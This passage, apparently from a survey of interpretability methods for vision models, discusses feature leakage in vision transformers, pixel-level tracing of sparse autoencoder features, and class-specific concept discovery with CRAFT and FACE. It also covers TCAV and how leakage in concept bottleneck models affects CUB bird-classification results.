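Transformers should have a bigger problem, since attention can connect any two patches from the first layer on. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the features of one part of an object reveal about its other parts. Metonymy means calling a thing by the name of something associated with it, and here the features of a bird's head may stand for the whole bird. A heatmap cannot reveal this leakage within an object, because the region it highlights really is the head.

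Their measure, part specificity, starts from pictures that an existing method has divided into parts. Each part of each picture has a feature vector. For every part, Aniraj and colleagues train a linear classifier that takes only that part's vectors and predicts attributes of the whole object, such as the shape of the bill or the colour of the wings. They then compare how well the right and the wrong parts predict each group of attributes:

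PS_g = (average score on the attributes of part g, using features from g) − (average score on the same attributes, using features from other parts)

The score is mean average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks pictures that have an attribute above those that lack it. Part specificity is the average of PS_g over all parts. If it is near zero, the classifier can predict the shape of the bill almost as well from the wings as from the head.

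The result depends on when the analyst masks the rest of the picture. With late masking, the whole picture goes through the transformer, and the analyst then averages the patch vectors inside the part. Many part-based methods work like this. With early masking, each part gets its own copy of the summary token. In every layer, this copy and the part's patches can attend only to one another, so the vector for the head contains no information from the wings.

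| Model | Birds (CUB), late | Birds (CUB), early | Faces (CelebA), late | Faces (CelebA), early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Early masking gave a higher part specificity than late masking for all seven models that Aniraj and colleagues tested with both. On faces, the score was 4 to 15 times as high. On birds, the ratio ranged from 1.2 for MAE, a transformer trained to reconstruct hidden patches, to 3.7 for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The severity of the leakage therefore varies a good deal.

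Training for locality had limited benefit. SelfPatch, which learns from individual patches, scored 0.047 on birds and 0.056 on faces with late masking. The segmentation model SAM scored 0.094 on faces but 0.017 on birds. Aniraj and colleagues suggest that SAM's training data contained many outlined faces, which would explain its higher score on them.

Given these results, DisParQ's DINOv2 features for a bird's head may contain information about the wings, and so may the attributes it records for the head.

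### Why correlated attributes do not explain the gap

Low part specificity doesn't prove leakage by itself. Birds with a certain head colour often have a certain wing colour, so a classifier could guess one from the other without seeing both. The comparison with early masking rules out this correlation as an explanation of the gap.

Suppose that, with early masking, head features predict head attributes with a score of 0.50 and wing features predict them with a score of 0.43, a difference of 0.07. These wing features contain information only from the wings, so the 0.43 reflects what the classifier can guess about heads from wings. With late masking, the scores might be 0.55 and 0.53, a difference of 0.02. The birds, labels, parts and natural correlations are the same in both cases. Wing features predict head attributes better with late masking because the transformer has copied some information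 about the head into them.

Correlations probably do explain why early masking gives birds much lower scores than faces. A bird's head and wings often share a colour, but wearing a hat has little correlation with smiling.

Transformers may also handle isolated fragments badly, but that should lower the scores of the right part as well as the wrong ones. It is hard to see why it would increase the difference between them so consistently.

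The experiment does not measure how much worse a particular explanation is as a result. A linear classifier can show that head features contain information about the wings, but a concept detector that takes those features as input might not use that information. Ordinary training will probably lead the detector to use it, though, because it improves the detector's predictions.

### What the chest X-rays add

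A part in a chest X-ray has no fixed list of attributes, because a lesion can appear in different places. Aniraj and colleagues therefore used a second measure on CheXpert, a large collection of X-rays in which radiologists have outlined findings on a few hundred images. For each finding, the researchers identified the part whose features gave the highest score and checked whether it overlapped the radiologists' outline.

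With RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, the part overlapped the outline 53% of the time with late masking and 62% with early masking. The score rose for nine of the ten findings, but unevenly. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, it rose from 0.40 to 0.90, which accounts for more than half of the average gain. All the reported scores for pneumothorax are multiples of 0.1, as would be expected with only about ten cases. The direction of the result seems fairly reliable, but the size of the average gain does not.

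The next model kept parts separate from the start by working in two stages, first finding the parts and then processing the pixels of each part separately. The best two-stage model overlapped the outlines 76% of the time, compared with 58% for a single-stage model.

This second comparison is harder to interpret because the two models find different parts. The best version computes its output with strict masks but its gradients with soft ones, so training can make the first stage include more pixels, and the parts grow. Another version uses strict masks throughout and prevents leakage in the second stage just as completely, yet it scored 56%, slightly below the single-stage model. Its parts often covered only the left lung. Any overlap with the outline counts as a success, so larger parts are more likely to succeed, and some of the rise from 58% to 76% may come from their size. The comparison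 between 53% and 62% is easier to interpret because it uses the same parts both times.

The two-stage design is also slower than the single-stage model, processing 143 pictures per second instead of 310, and needs about 2.2 times as much computation. The separate parts are also worse at predicting some attributes. On faces, mean average precision fell from 72.0% to 63.5%. On X-rays, the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect ranking, fell from 87.6% to 81.0%. On birds, precision fell by only half a point.

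Aniraj and colleagues recovered the loss by adding the two stages' scores, which raised the result on X-rays to 88.4%. They conclude that the design does not force a choice between accuracy and interpretability. I am inclined to accept this only in part, because the first stage receives the whole image.

 The combined score therefore no longer comes with a guarantee that each prediction rests on the part it names.

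### Tracing a feature back to its pixels

The alternative is to let information move and then follow it back. Kim, Han and Kwak do this with what they call an instance-specific effective receptive field. For a feature k with activation z_k in picture I, it is the set

{(p, A(p | z_k, I)) : p in I}

where A is the attribution of pixel or patch p to the activation. In other words, it is an attribution map that explains a feature instead of a class. The ordinary receptive field depends only on the architecture, whereas this map belongs to one feature in one picture.

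For convolutional networks, they calculate it layer by layer. Each feature vector is a sum of contributions from positions in the layer below, and each position's share is proportional to how far its contribution extends in the direction of the total. If two positions contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4) to the vector (3, 4), their shares are 9/25 and 16/25, or 36% and 64%. The vector's map is then 36% of the first position's map plus 64% of the second's.

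For vision transformers, Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation (CAFE) uses AttnLRP to trace the relevance of one sparse autoencoder feature back through the encoder and the transformer to the image patches. Unlike FaCT, which gets exact pixel sums from a specially built network, CAFE works on ordinary pretrained transformers.

CAFE's map can differ greatly from an activation heatmap. One feature in a CLIP transformer responds to pictures that suggest despair. In one such picture, its activation peaks on an irrelevant patch of background, while CAFE's map marks some spilled pills. The activation of another feature, in layer 22, peaks in seemingly arbitrary places. CAFE's maps for it mark three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so Kim, Han and Kwak named it "three". They found that such scattered features are rare in early layers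 and more common in later ones.

CAFE can also explain features of the summary token, which has no position in the picture and therefore no heatmap of its own. For one such feature, which responds to green pictures, CAFE's map marks green areas throughout the scene.

To test the maps, Kim, Han and Kwak trained an autoencoder for each layer of the CLIP transformer and ran insertion tests, measuring how quickly the inserted patches restored a feature's original activation. Patches ranked by CAFE generally restored it faster than patches ranked by the feature's own activation. AttnLRP gave the best ranking, followed closely by integrated gradients.

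This is good evidence that where a feature is active can be a poor guide to which patches activate it. It is weaker evidence that CAFE's map is the right one, since several different sets of patches might be enough to restore the activation, as with other insertion tests. A feature for "three" also shows the limits of any map, because the number is a relation between the objects and is not located in any one of them.

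To get one score per patch, Kim, Han and Kwak take the length of a vector of attributions. This length is never negative, so a patch that suppressed the feature can look the same on the map as one that supported it. They also say they do not claim formal causal identification, although *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, an earlier account of the idea, used stronger language.

 

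*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) presented its maps as causal explanations, but acknowledged that people have to judge by eye which features count as non-local, and that this is subjective.

### Concept maps that stop at the feature map

Recent methods such as ConEx, by Elisha and colleagues, still use position to locate the evidence for a concept. For convolutional networks, ConEx multiplies a map of where the concept is active in the last feature map by a map of how much relevance LRP assigns to the concept's channels there. A region stands out only if both values are high, which removes places where the concept is present but irrelevant to the class. However, neither map traces the evidence through the layers below, so the method still assumes that the evidence lies beneath the active cells.

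The assumption seems to work reasonably well for convolutional networks. On a ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures, ConEx scored 59.11 for insertion (higher is better) and 8.49 for deletion (lower is better), compared with 49.12 and 11.54 for integrated gradients. But these tests only measure how well a map finds the regions important to the class, so they don't show whether it puts each concept's evidence in the right place.

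Elisha and colleagues leave localisation in vision transformers as an open problem, because a patch's position in the network no longer corresponds reliably to a position in the picture. They still build concept directions for these models by averaging the layer-6 vectors of the patches that overlap a concept. This is late masking, so a direction for "yellow beak" may include information about the rest of the bird. For convolutional networks, they mask the surroundings at every layer, which is closer to early masking. Their concept directions match new examples less well in transformers, with an average similarity of 0.51 to 0.53, compared with 0.67 to 0.69 in convolutional networks. They attribute this to the difficulty of working with patches, and leakage could be part of that difficulty.

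A faithfulness score may not detect such problems. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, 2025) tests whether a simple linear model can reproduce the network's outputs from the concepts, and compares the outputs for all classes instead of only the predicted one. By this standard, many methods with convincing pictures were unfaithful.

What the linear model receives determines whether a test of this kind is sensitive to position. In the worked case for FaCT, concept A had activations of 2 and 1 at two positions with weights of 0.9 and 0.2, so it contributed 2.0 to the logit. Swapping the two activations without changing the weights would leave the total activation at 3 but reduce the contribution to 1.3. A linear model that received only the total could not detect the swap, while one that received both activations could. Even then, the test would only check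 positions in the feature map. Identifying the pixels that produced those activations requires an attribution map or an experiment that changes the image.

### Following the evidence or confining it

Tracing doesn't change the model or its accuracy, and it can handle concepts that depend on several distant regions. But a highlighted patch can no longer simply be read as the concept. The map may be scattered, it requires an extra backward pass for each feature, and in an ordinary transformer it depends on a rule for dividing credit. If a detector for "black bill" relies on the legs, a good map will show the legs, but tracing won't stop the detector from using them.

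Confining the evidence for a concept to one part of the image makes it safer to assume that the evidence lies where the heatmap shows it, but this takes more computation and often reduces accuracy. It also prevents the model from learning useful concepts that depend on more than one part. A feature for "three" could not combine three objects if each went through the network alone. The shapes of the masks could also carry some information from one part to another, because the first stage of the two-stage model processes the whole image to produce them.

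Aniraj and colleagues worry that a medical model may base its predictions on a chest drain instead of the diseased tissue. Tracing should reveal the drain wherever it lies. Separate processing stops a drain outside the lung from affecting the lung's score, but a drain that crosses the lung is inside the mask, and a part-level explanation would show only the lung. Finding the drain would still require a pixel map of the confined model.

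## Does a concept belong to one class?

Many methods tie each concept to one class because they search the pictures of one class at a time. ACE, ProtoPNet and CRAFT do this, as do two later methods, FACE and the Visual Concept Connectome. The floor of a sports hall could be evidence for both "basketball" and "volleyball", but these methods would have to find it separately for each.

### Factorising the crops of one class

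In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues crop the pictures that the network assigns to one class, enlarge each crop to the network's input size, and average its activations over all positions of the feature map. Each crop then gives one row of a matrix A, and non-negative matrix factorisation solves

minimise ½‖A − UVᵀ‖² with U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

As before, V contains the concept directions and U the amount of each concept, here in each crop. Imagine a layer with three channels and three crops from basketball pictures. The factorisation finds the directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3):

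| Crop | Activations | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Floor | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| Ball on the floor | (4, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 |

The last row works because 2 × (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). Real activations never fit exactly, since CRAFT describes all the crops of a class with only 25 concepts. For a new picture, CRAFT keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative amounts that best fit the picture's activations.

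The same activations can sometimes be split into concepts in more than one way. If two crops have the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce them exactly, and each crop contains both concepts. The directions (3, 1) and (1, 3) also reproduce them exactly, but then each crop contains only one concept. Fel and colleagues found little variation between runs, though they acknowledge that nothing guarantees a unique solution.

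Concepts near the output can also be hard to interpret, because a network tends to merge the different features of a class just before it separates the classes. CRAFT addresses this by taking the 10% of crops that contain the most of an unclear concept and factorising their activations again at an earlier layer to find narrower concepts. Fel and colleagues showed crops to 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people, and asked whether each crop fitted the original concept or the narrower one better. Both groups chose the narrower concept about 75% of the time.

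### Sobol indices

To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each one by a random factor between 0 and 1, runs the later layers, and records the output Y. It repeats this with many sets of factors. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all factors except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where Mᵢ is the concept's own factor. In words, hold all the other factors still, measure how much the output varies with this one, average over many settings of the others, and divide by the output's total variance.

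If the output is 3M₁ + M₂, the two variances are in the ratio 9 to 1, so the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. This exaggerates the difference between the concepts, whose effects are in the ratio 3 to 1, because variance depends on the square of the effect. If the output is M₁ × M₂, each concept matters only when the other is present, and each has an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. These sum to 1.14 because both indices include the whole interaction, which a complete attribution would have to divide between the concepts.

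### Preserving the predictions

The factorisation minimises the error in the activations, but errors of the same size can affect the prediction very differently. Suppose the logits of two classes are five times the first and second activations, respectively, and the activations are (1.0, 0.9). The first class then has a probability of 62%. Approximating the activations as (1.1, 1.0) leaves this probability unchanged, while approximating them as (0.9, 1.0) has an error of the same size but gives the second class 62%.

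Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found such changes in a real network. They took pictures that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's approximation. For the class "train", only 40% of the predictions were still correct. Their method, FACE, adds a penalty to the factorisation:

minimise ½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p‖q)

Here p contains the class probabilities that the network computes from A, and q contains those it computes from UVᵀ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) is zero when p and q are equal. In the example above, it is 0 for the harmless approximation and 0.12 for the other. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

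| ResNet-34 on ImageNet | Error in activations (lower is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) | Concept deletion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |

ICE, an earlier factorisation method, approximated the activations best but the predictions worst, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a factorisation has kept the information the classifier uses. FACE's advantage over CRAFT in divergence is small here but larger on MobileNetV2, a compact network, where FACE's divergence was 0.221 and CRAFT's was 0.400.

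Bhusal and colleagues also prove that the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, summed over all classes, cannot exceed √(2 · KL). This limit is rather loose. For a KL divergence of 0.220 it is 0.66, which would still allow a third of the probability to move between classes.

FACE sometimes gives a different explanation from CRAFT. For a network that recognises grey hair, CRAFT's leading concept marks the hair, while FACE's marks the face. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. The penalty alone can't establish this, because it only requires the 25 concepts together to reproduce the output, and more than one set of concepts might do so. The deletion scores are better evidence for FACE's ranking, but they are averages, so they don't establish what the network relies on to recognise grey hair.

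The penalty compares the probabilities of all classes, so the concepts for "basketball" must also preserve the probability of "volleyball" on the same pictures. This is useful for studying confusions between classes. But FACE still produces a separate list of concepts for each class. It also works only on convolutional networks, and λ needs tuning for each dataset. Bhusal and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and 10⁵ for celebrity faces.

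### Linking one class's concepts across layers

CRAFT finds narrower concepts in earlier layers but doesn't measure how much they contribute to the original concepts. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) builds a graph for one class. The nodes are concepts from several layers, and weighted links connect them.

The method starts with 50 pictures of the class and divides each into regions by clustering its features at the highest chosen layer. It then divides each region again using the features of the layer below, and continues downwards. Every region goes through the network on its own, with the rest of the picture set to zero, so its features contain nothing from its surroundings. A second round of clustering groups similar regions from different pictures, and the centre of each group becomes a concept.

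The links extend the sensitivity score of Kim and colleagues from class logits to later concepts. Kowal and colleagues take a small step along an early concept's direction and check whether the features at a later layer move closer to a later concept's centre. The link's weight is the fraction of the later concept's regions whose features move closer. In a graph for "tow truck", the concepts "wheel" and "asphalt" lead to a later concept, "wheel on the road".

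As in the original score, only the sign of the effect counts, so a weight of 0.5 doesn't mean the early concept supplies half of the later one. FaCT does calculate such shares, and finds that "curve" contributes 2.9% of "wheel", but it requires a B-cos network, whereas Kowal and colleagues can analyse ordinary convolutional networks and transformers.

In graphs that covered every layer, the number of concepts peaked at around 20, about a third of the way through the network, and fell to about two just before the output, usually one for the object and one for its background. The early layers had many concepts with weak links, which Kowal and colleagues attribute to colours and textures that classes share. If they are right, making a separate graph for each class repeats the same early concepts. A graph of four layers took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and a graph of all layers took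 36 hours. Covering the 1,000 ImageNet classes would therefore take about ten days with four-layer graphs, or about four years with graphs of all layers.

### Why work on one class at a time?

Most people don't need all 1,000 classes. Someone who wants to know why a network classifies certain pictures as "chain saw" can use CRAFT, which finds six concepts: the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The jeans and the tree trunk suggest that the network uses the scene as well as the tool.

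Fel and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions on new pictures. They divided participants' accuracy by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM, the best of the heatmap methods. For red foxes and kit foxes, CRAFT scored 0.87, so people did worse with its explanations than without them. None of the heatmap methods clearly helped with the foxes either, so the class-by-class search is not obviously the cause.

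A short list of concepts also makes Sobol indices practical to compute. The number of runs of the later layers is roughly the number of sampling rounds times the number of concepts, so 32 rounds with 25 concepts take about 800 runs.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) used NMF and PCA to factorise all classes together, as baselines for a new method, but cautions that both could be less effective than when applied to one class at a time. This seems likely if the number of concepts stays small, since 25 directions can't describe 1,000 classes in much detail.

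Some designers also restrict concepts to one class to keep unwanted evidence out. *Attribute-formed Class-specific Concept Space* (2025) studies classifiers that compare a picture with written descriptions and compute the class from the scores. These classifiers generally did better when every class could use all the descriptions than when each could use only its own. The paper attributes some of the advantage of earlier models to spurious cues. Excluding such cues can be sensible when building a classifier, but the same restriction could hide a cue that the classifier uses when the goal is to explain an existing one.

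### A basketball picture labelled "volleyball"

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show what a shared set of concepts adds when a network confuses two classes. Their FaCT version of DenseNet-121 labelled a picture of basketball "volleyball". The pixel maps for the two logits didn't make the reason clear, so they calculated each concept's contribution to both logits and selected six concepts from the leading 12 for each:

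| Concept | Contributes to "basketball" | Contributes to "volleyball" |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Yes | Yes |
| Jersey | Yes | Yes |
| Person in a sports shirt | Yes | Yes |
| Limbs | Yes | Yes |
| A concept associated with volleyball | No | Yes |
| A concept associated with basketball | Yes | No |

The pictures that activate the jersey concept most come from both sports. Ghorbani and colleagues had earlier found that jerseys were the leading concept for "basketball" in another network. But a concept can be the most important one for a class and still do little to separate it from a similar class, which a ranking for "basketball" alone cannot show.

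Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also applied CRAFT to the same picture, once for each class. The concepts were easy to understand, but similar ones appeared for both classes. For instance, each class had a concept that seemed to show the floor. A reader could only guess that the two were the same, because nothing in CRAFT's output connected them.

We can't compare the Sobol indices between the lists either, because each index is a fraction of the variance of its own logit. If "floor" has an index of 0.3 for both classes, but the volleyball logit varies over twice the range, the floor has about twice the effect on the volleyball logit as on the other. FaCT's contributions are in the units of the logits, so we can subtract them, as in the school-bus and fire-engine example.

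Without that subtraction, the four shared concepts explain why both logits were high, but not necessarily why "volleyball" had the higher one. The percentages that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use here identify the leading concepts but do not directly show the difference.

The comparison with CRAFT is also limited. It covers one picture, and the two explanations describe different networks because CRAFT ran on a conventional ResNet-50 instead of the B-cos DenseNet-121. The comparison does show that separate lists lack a connection, which follows from how CRAFT works, but not how often a user would be misled.

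### How many classes share a concept?

One picture can't tell us whether shared concepts are common, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues calculated the concept-label entropy of FaCT's concepts. For concept k, let pₖ(l) be the share of its total activation that falls on pictures with label l. The entropy is

Hₖ = −Σₗ pₖ(l) log pₖ(l)

The entropy is 0 if the concept is active in only one class. If the activation is spread evenly over n classes, the entropy is log n, which is 0.7 for two classes, 2.3 for ten and 6.9 for all 1,000. An entropy of 3 therefore corresponds to an even spread over about 20 classes.

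Concept entropy varied widely in both DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer, even in late layers. "Fox head" was active in only two classes, while "animal eyes", "fur" and "white shirt" were active in many. Class-specific concepts included "ping-pong ball" in DenseNet-121, and "junco beak" and "Saint Bernard's brown fur" in the transformer. An earlier block of DenseNet-121 had a larger proportion of widely shared concepts, which is consistent with Kowal and colleagues' explanation for their weak early links.

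The assumption that a concept belongs to one class holds for some concepts but not others. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues plot the distribution but don't state the fraction of concepts for which the assumption holds.

The measure also depends on how the dataset defines its classes. ImageNet treats more than 100 dog breeds as separate classes, so a dog-muzzle concept that responded evenly to 100 of them would have an entropy of 4.6, although it concerns only one kind of animal. Always-on concepts would also count as widely shared.

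More importantly, the entropy measures where a concept is active, not whether it affects the output there. "White shirt" could be active in pictures from hundreds of classes but raise the logit of only a few. Replacing the activations in the formula with FaCT's positive contributions to each picture's predicted class would give a better estimate of how many classes a concept contributes to.

### The price of a shared dictionary

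Computing Sobol indices for one image would take roughly 260,000 to 520,000 runs of the later layers with FaCT's 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and CRAFT's usual 32 rounds of sampling. The deletion test therefore used only four rounds, which still took more than 32,000 runs per image.

Much of this work may be unnecessary. A concept that is absent from a picture has an activation of zero, and multiplying zero by a random factor changes nothing, so its Sobol index is zero. If we test only the concepts that can be active, at most 784 in the earlier 7-by-7 example, four rounds take about 3,100 runs and 32 rounds about 25,000. Both are still far more than CRAFT's 800, and skipping absent concepts would help less in early layers, which have more positions and more active concepts. FaCT's own contributions don't require these runs.

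A shared dictionary isn't necessarily larger than all the class lists together. In one comparison, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran CRAFT with 16 concepts for each ImageNet class, or 16,000 in total. Someone interested in one class can ignore the other 15,984, whereas any entry in a shared dictionary might matter to that class.

Machines can now cheaply name thousands of concepts, which would be slow to do by hand. *ConceptScope* (2025) used a model that reads images and text to label all 3,103 concepts in a dictionary for about $7. At that rate, labeling 16,384 concepts would cost about $37. Checking the names would probably take much more effort.

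### Can we match separate lists afterwards?

If the two floor concepts come from the same layer of the same network, their directions lie in the same activation space, so we can calculate the cosine between them and treat a value close to 1 as a match.

Matching concepts across classes by cosine similarity requires a threshold, and a high cosine can mislead. In the earlier example with two exact factorisations, the directions (3, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.95, yet one solution finds a single concept in each crop and the other finds a mixture. One-to-one matching would also miss part of the overlap if one class had a single "floor" concept and the other had separate concepts for polished wood and painted lines.

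Another test is whether the two concepts respond to the same pictures, which is how *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares concepts from two different models. For our two classes, we would fit both lists to the same set of basketball and volleyball pictures and correlate the two amounts of "floor" across those pictures.

The amount of a concept measured in an image depends on which other concepts are in the list. Suppose the basketball list contains only "floor", with the direction (1, 0), and the volleyball list contains the same "floor" concept plus "net", with the direction (0.6, 0.8). A crop showing only a net has the activations (0.6, 0.8). Fitting these with the volleyball list correctly gives one unit of net and no floor. With the basketball list, the best fit is 0.6 units of floor, even though "floor" has the same direction in both lists.

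Kowal and colleagues compared two class graphs using a picture of a tricycle that a ResNet-50 had labelled "rickshaw". They divided the picture into regions and checked whether each region's features were closer to a concept from the tricycle graph or the rickshaw graph. The wheels and handlebars were closer to tricycle concepts, while the folding hood and the background were closer to rickshaw concepts from the second layer onwards. This suggests a plausible cause of the mistake. But the procedure assigns each region to one class, so it can't show that a wheel supports both classes.

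Finding the matches would also not be enough to explain a confusion. We would still have to merge the matching concepts, fit the combined list to the picture again, and measure every concept's effect on both logits in the same units, which amounts to building a small shared dictionary.

For two classes, it would be simpler to factorise their crops together from the start. CRAFT allows this because the matrix A can contain crops from any set of pictures. Fifty concepts for basketball and volleyball together would keep the list short, and computing Sobol indices would take about 1,600 runs per logit. But the user must know in advance which classes to combine, and a mistake involving a third class would require a new factorisation.

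## What happens when the list of concepts is fixed in advance?

Even when a user chooses the classes for CRAFT, the algorithm finds the concepts. Many other methods start from a list of concepts that, unlike FaCT's, already have names, such as "striped" or "curved beak". The list may come from a user's hypothesis, labels people gave to the training pictures, or a language model.

### Testing a network for one concept

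Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the method of Kim and colleagues, answers questions about a trained network, such as whether its zebra logit depends on stripes. The direction v for "striped" comes from comparing striped pictures with random ones, and the score is the fraction of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity ∇h · v, where h computes the zebra logit from the layer's activations:

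TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with ∇h · v > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

Any two sets of pictures give some direction, and a meaningless direction can get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many sets of random pictures and accept the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The test can check a specific suspicion without changing the network, but it assumes that v represents only the named concept. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways this assumption can fail. The directions for one concept may be inconsistent between layers, be entangled with other concepts, or depend on where the concept appears in the picture.

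A layer with one channel for stripes and one for grassland is enough to illustrate entanglement. If most of the striped examples are zebras on grassland, the direction for "striped" might be (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the logit depends only on grassland, so its gradient is (0, 1). The sensitivity is then 0.6 in every picture, and "striped" gets the maximum score of 1 although stripes don't affect the logit. Repeating the test with new random pictures wouldn't reveal the error unless they also contained grassland. Striped shirts and sofas would be better examples. Nicolson and colleagues found in a skin-cancer classifier that the choice of contrasting pictures can substantially change what a direction means.

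### Predicting through a list

A concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds the list into the classifier. A concept predictor g turns the picture into one score per concept, and a label predictor f, often a single linear layer, computes the class from those scores:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The training pictures need labels for the concepts as well as for the class, but a user can then correct the model's concept scores by hand. Suppose the logit for a bird species is 3 times the score for "curved beak" plus the score for "red wing", and the model gives these concepts scores of 0.1 and 0.9. The logit is 1.2. A birdwatcher who sees that the beak is curved can change 0.1 to 1, which raises the logit to 3.9.

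Labelling every concept in thousands of pictures is expensive. Label-free CBMs (Oikarinen et al., 2023) instead use a language model to propose a list of concepts for each class. CLIP then estimates how well each picture matches each phrase, and these estimates replace the human labels. This makes it practical to build a bottleneck for a large dataset, but nobody has checked whether a particular picture shows a "curved beak".

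### Omission and leakage

A fixed list of concepts can fail because it omits something the model uses, or because a concept's score carries information that the concept's name doesn't cover, which is called leakage.

With TCAV, omitting a concept leaves a gap in the user's knowledge but doesn't make the scores for other concepts worse. If nobody tests the horse classifier for watermarks, for example, nobody learns about them. In a CBM, omitting a concept can cause leakage. The label predictor receives only the concept scores, so training that rewards accurate class predictions can lead the concept predictor to encode the missing information in the scores for the listed concepts.

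For example, suppose two species both have curved beaks and differ only in leg colour, which is not on the list. The concept predictor could give "curved beak" a score of 0.9 for one species and 0.7 for the other. Both scores correctly indicate a curved beak, and the label predictor can separate the species with a threshold of 0.8. A user would see two birds with curved beaks and no reason for the different labels. A user who confirmed the curved beak by changing 0.7 to 1 by hand would also give the label predictor evidence for the wrong species.

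Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage as information. If the two species are equally common, the true annotation "curved beak" carries no information about which one is pictured, while the score carries one bit. The paper distinguishes this leakage between a concept and the class from leakage between concepts, where the score for one concept contains information about another.

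Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, but the model could still mark a concept as present because it had recognised the species.

Some leakage may be useful. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that an incomplete list of concepts can make leakage necessary for a model to be accurate and still let users correct it. This position is reasonable if the main goal is good predictions, but a user who wants an explanation will find part of the reason for a prediction misnamed or unnamed.

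### Where does the accuracy on bird pictures come from?

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in CUB-200, the dataset researchers most often use to test CBMs. One annotator per picture recorded which of 312 attributes the bird had. Koh and colleagues reduced these to 112 concepts and took a majority vote within each species, so all pictures of a species now have the same concept labels.

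These class-level labels agree with the annotations of individual pictures only about 82% of the time. Restricting the comparison to annotations that the annotator was sure of raises agreement to 84%. Sometimes the label gives a leg colour when the picture doesn't show the legs. In about 64% of the disagreements, the annotator saw a concept that the label marks as absent, which can happen when the sexes of a species look different.

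A network that recognised the species and looked up its labels in a table would therefore get 100% for concept accuracy without checking the picture for any of the concepts, while one that correctly reported what each picture shows would get about 82%. The usual CBMs get about 95% with these labels, which suggests that they infer many concepts from the species.

Saralajew and colleagues also asked how well the concepts could predict the species if a model used them as intended. They gave classifiers each picture's concept annotations instead of the picture. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while widely used CBMs exceed 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict limit, because the annotations contain errors and record only whether a concept is present, whereas a network may see how strongly a beak is curved. But the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

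Some models bypass their own concept scores. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a score and a vector, but predicts the class from the vectors. When Saralajew and colleagues trained one on the annotations of individual pictures, it classified 67.5% of the birds correctly. A linear classifier that received only the concept scores reached 52.2%, or 38.8% when the scores were rounded to 0 or 1. A user who reads the scores therefore doesn't see everything the CEM uses. A standard CBM had almost no such gap: the model reached 58.2%, and a classifier using its scores reached 57.2%.

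The rest must enter through the scores themselves. To find out how, Saralajew and colleagues limited the area of the picture that a score could depend on. They used BagNets, convolutional networks in which each feature depends only on a small patch, and used the best match among all the patches as the concept's score. They trained the networks on the class-level concept labels alone, then froze the networks and measured how well a linear classifier could recover the species from the scores.

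| Network | Area each feature can see | Species recovered from the scores | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the picture | 72% | 95.8% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

The fall from 72% to 43% is good evidence that the ResNet-50's concept scores contain a lot of information from outside any one small patch. Some of that information may be legitimate. Concept accuracy falls too, because a small patch can't show the shape of a wing or a pattern of several colours. A BagNet also differs from a ResNet-50 in ways other than patch size. Saralajew and colleagues therefore don't treat the differences as exact causal effects.

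They point out that BagNet-33's 43% is close to the 37.5% for the true annotations. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the 43% comes from training on class-level labels and the 37.5% from the annotations of individual pictures. The same BagNet trained on individual annotations gave 25%.

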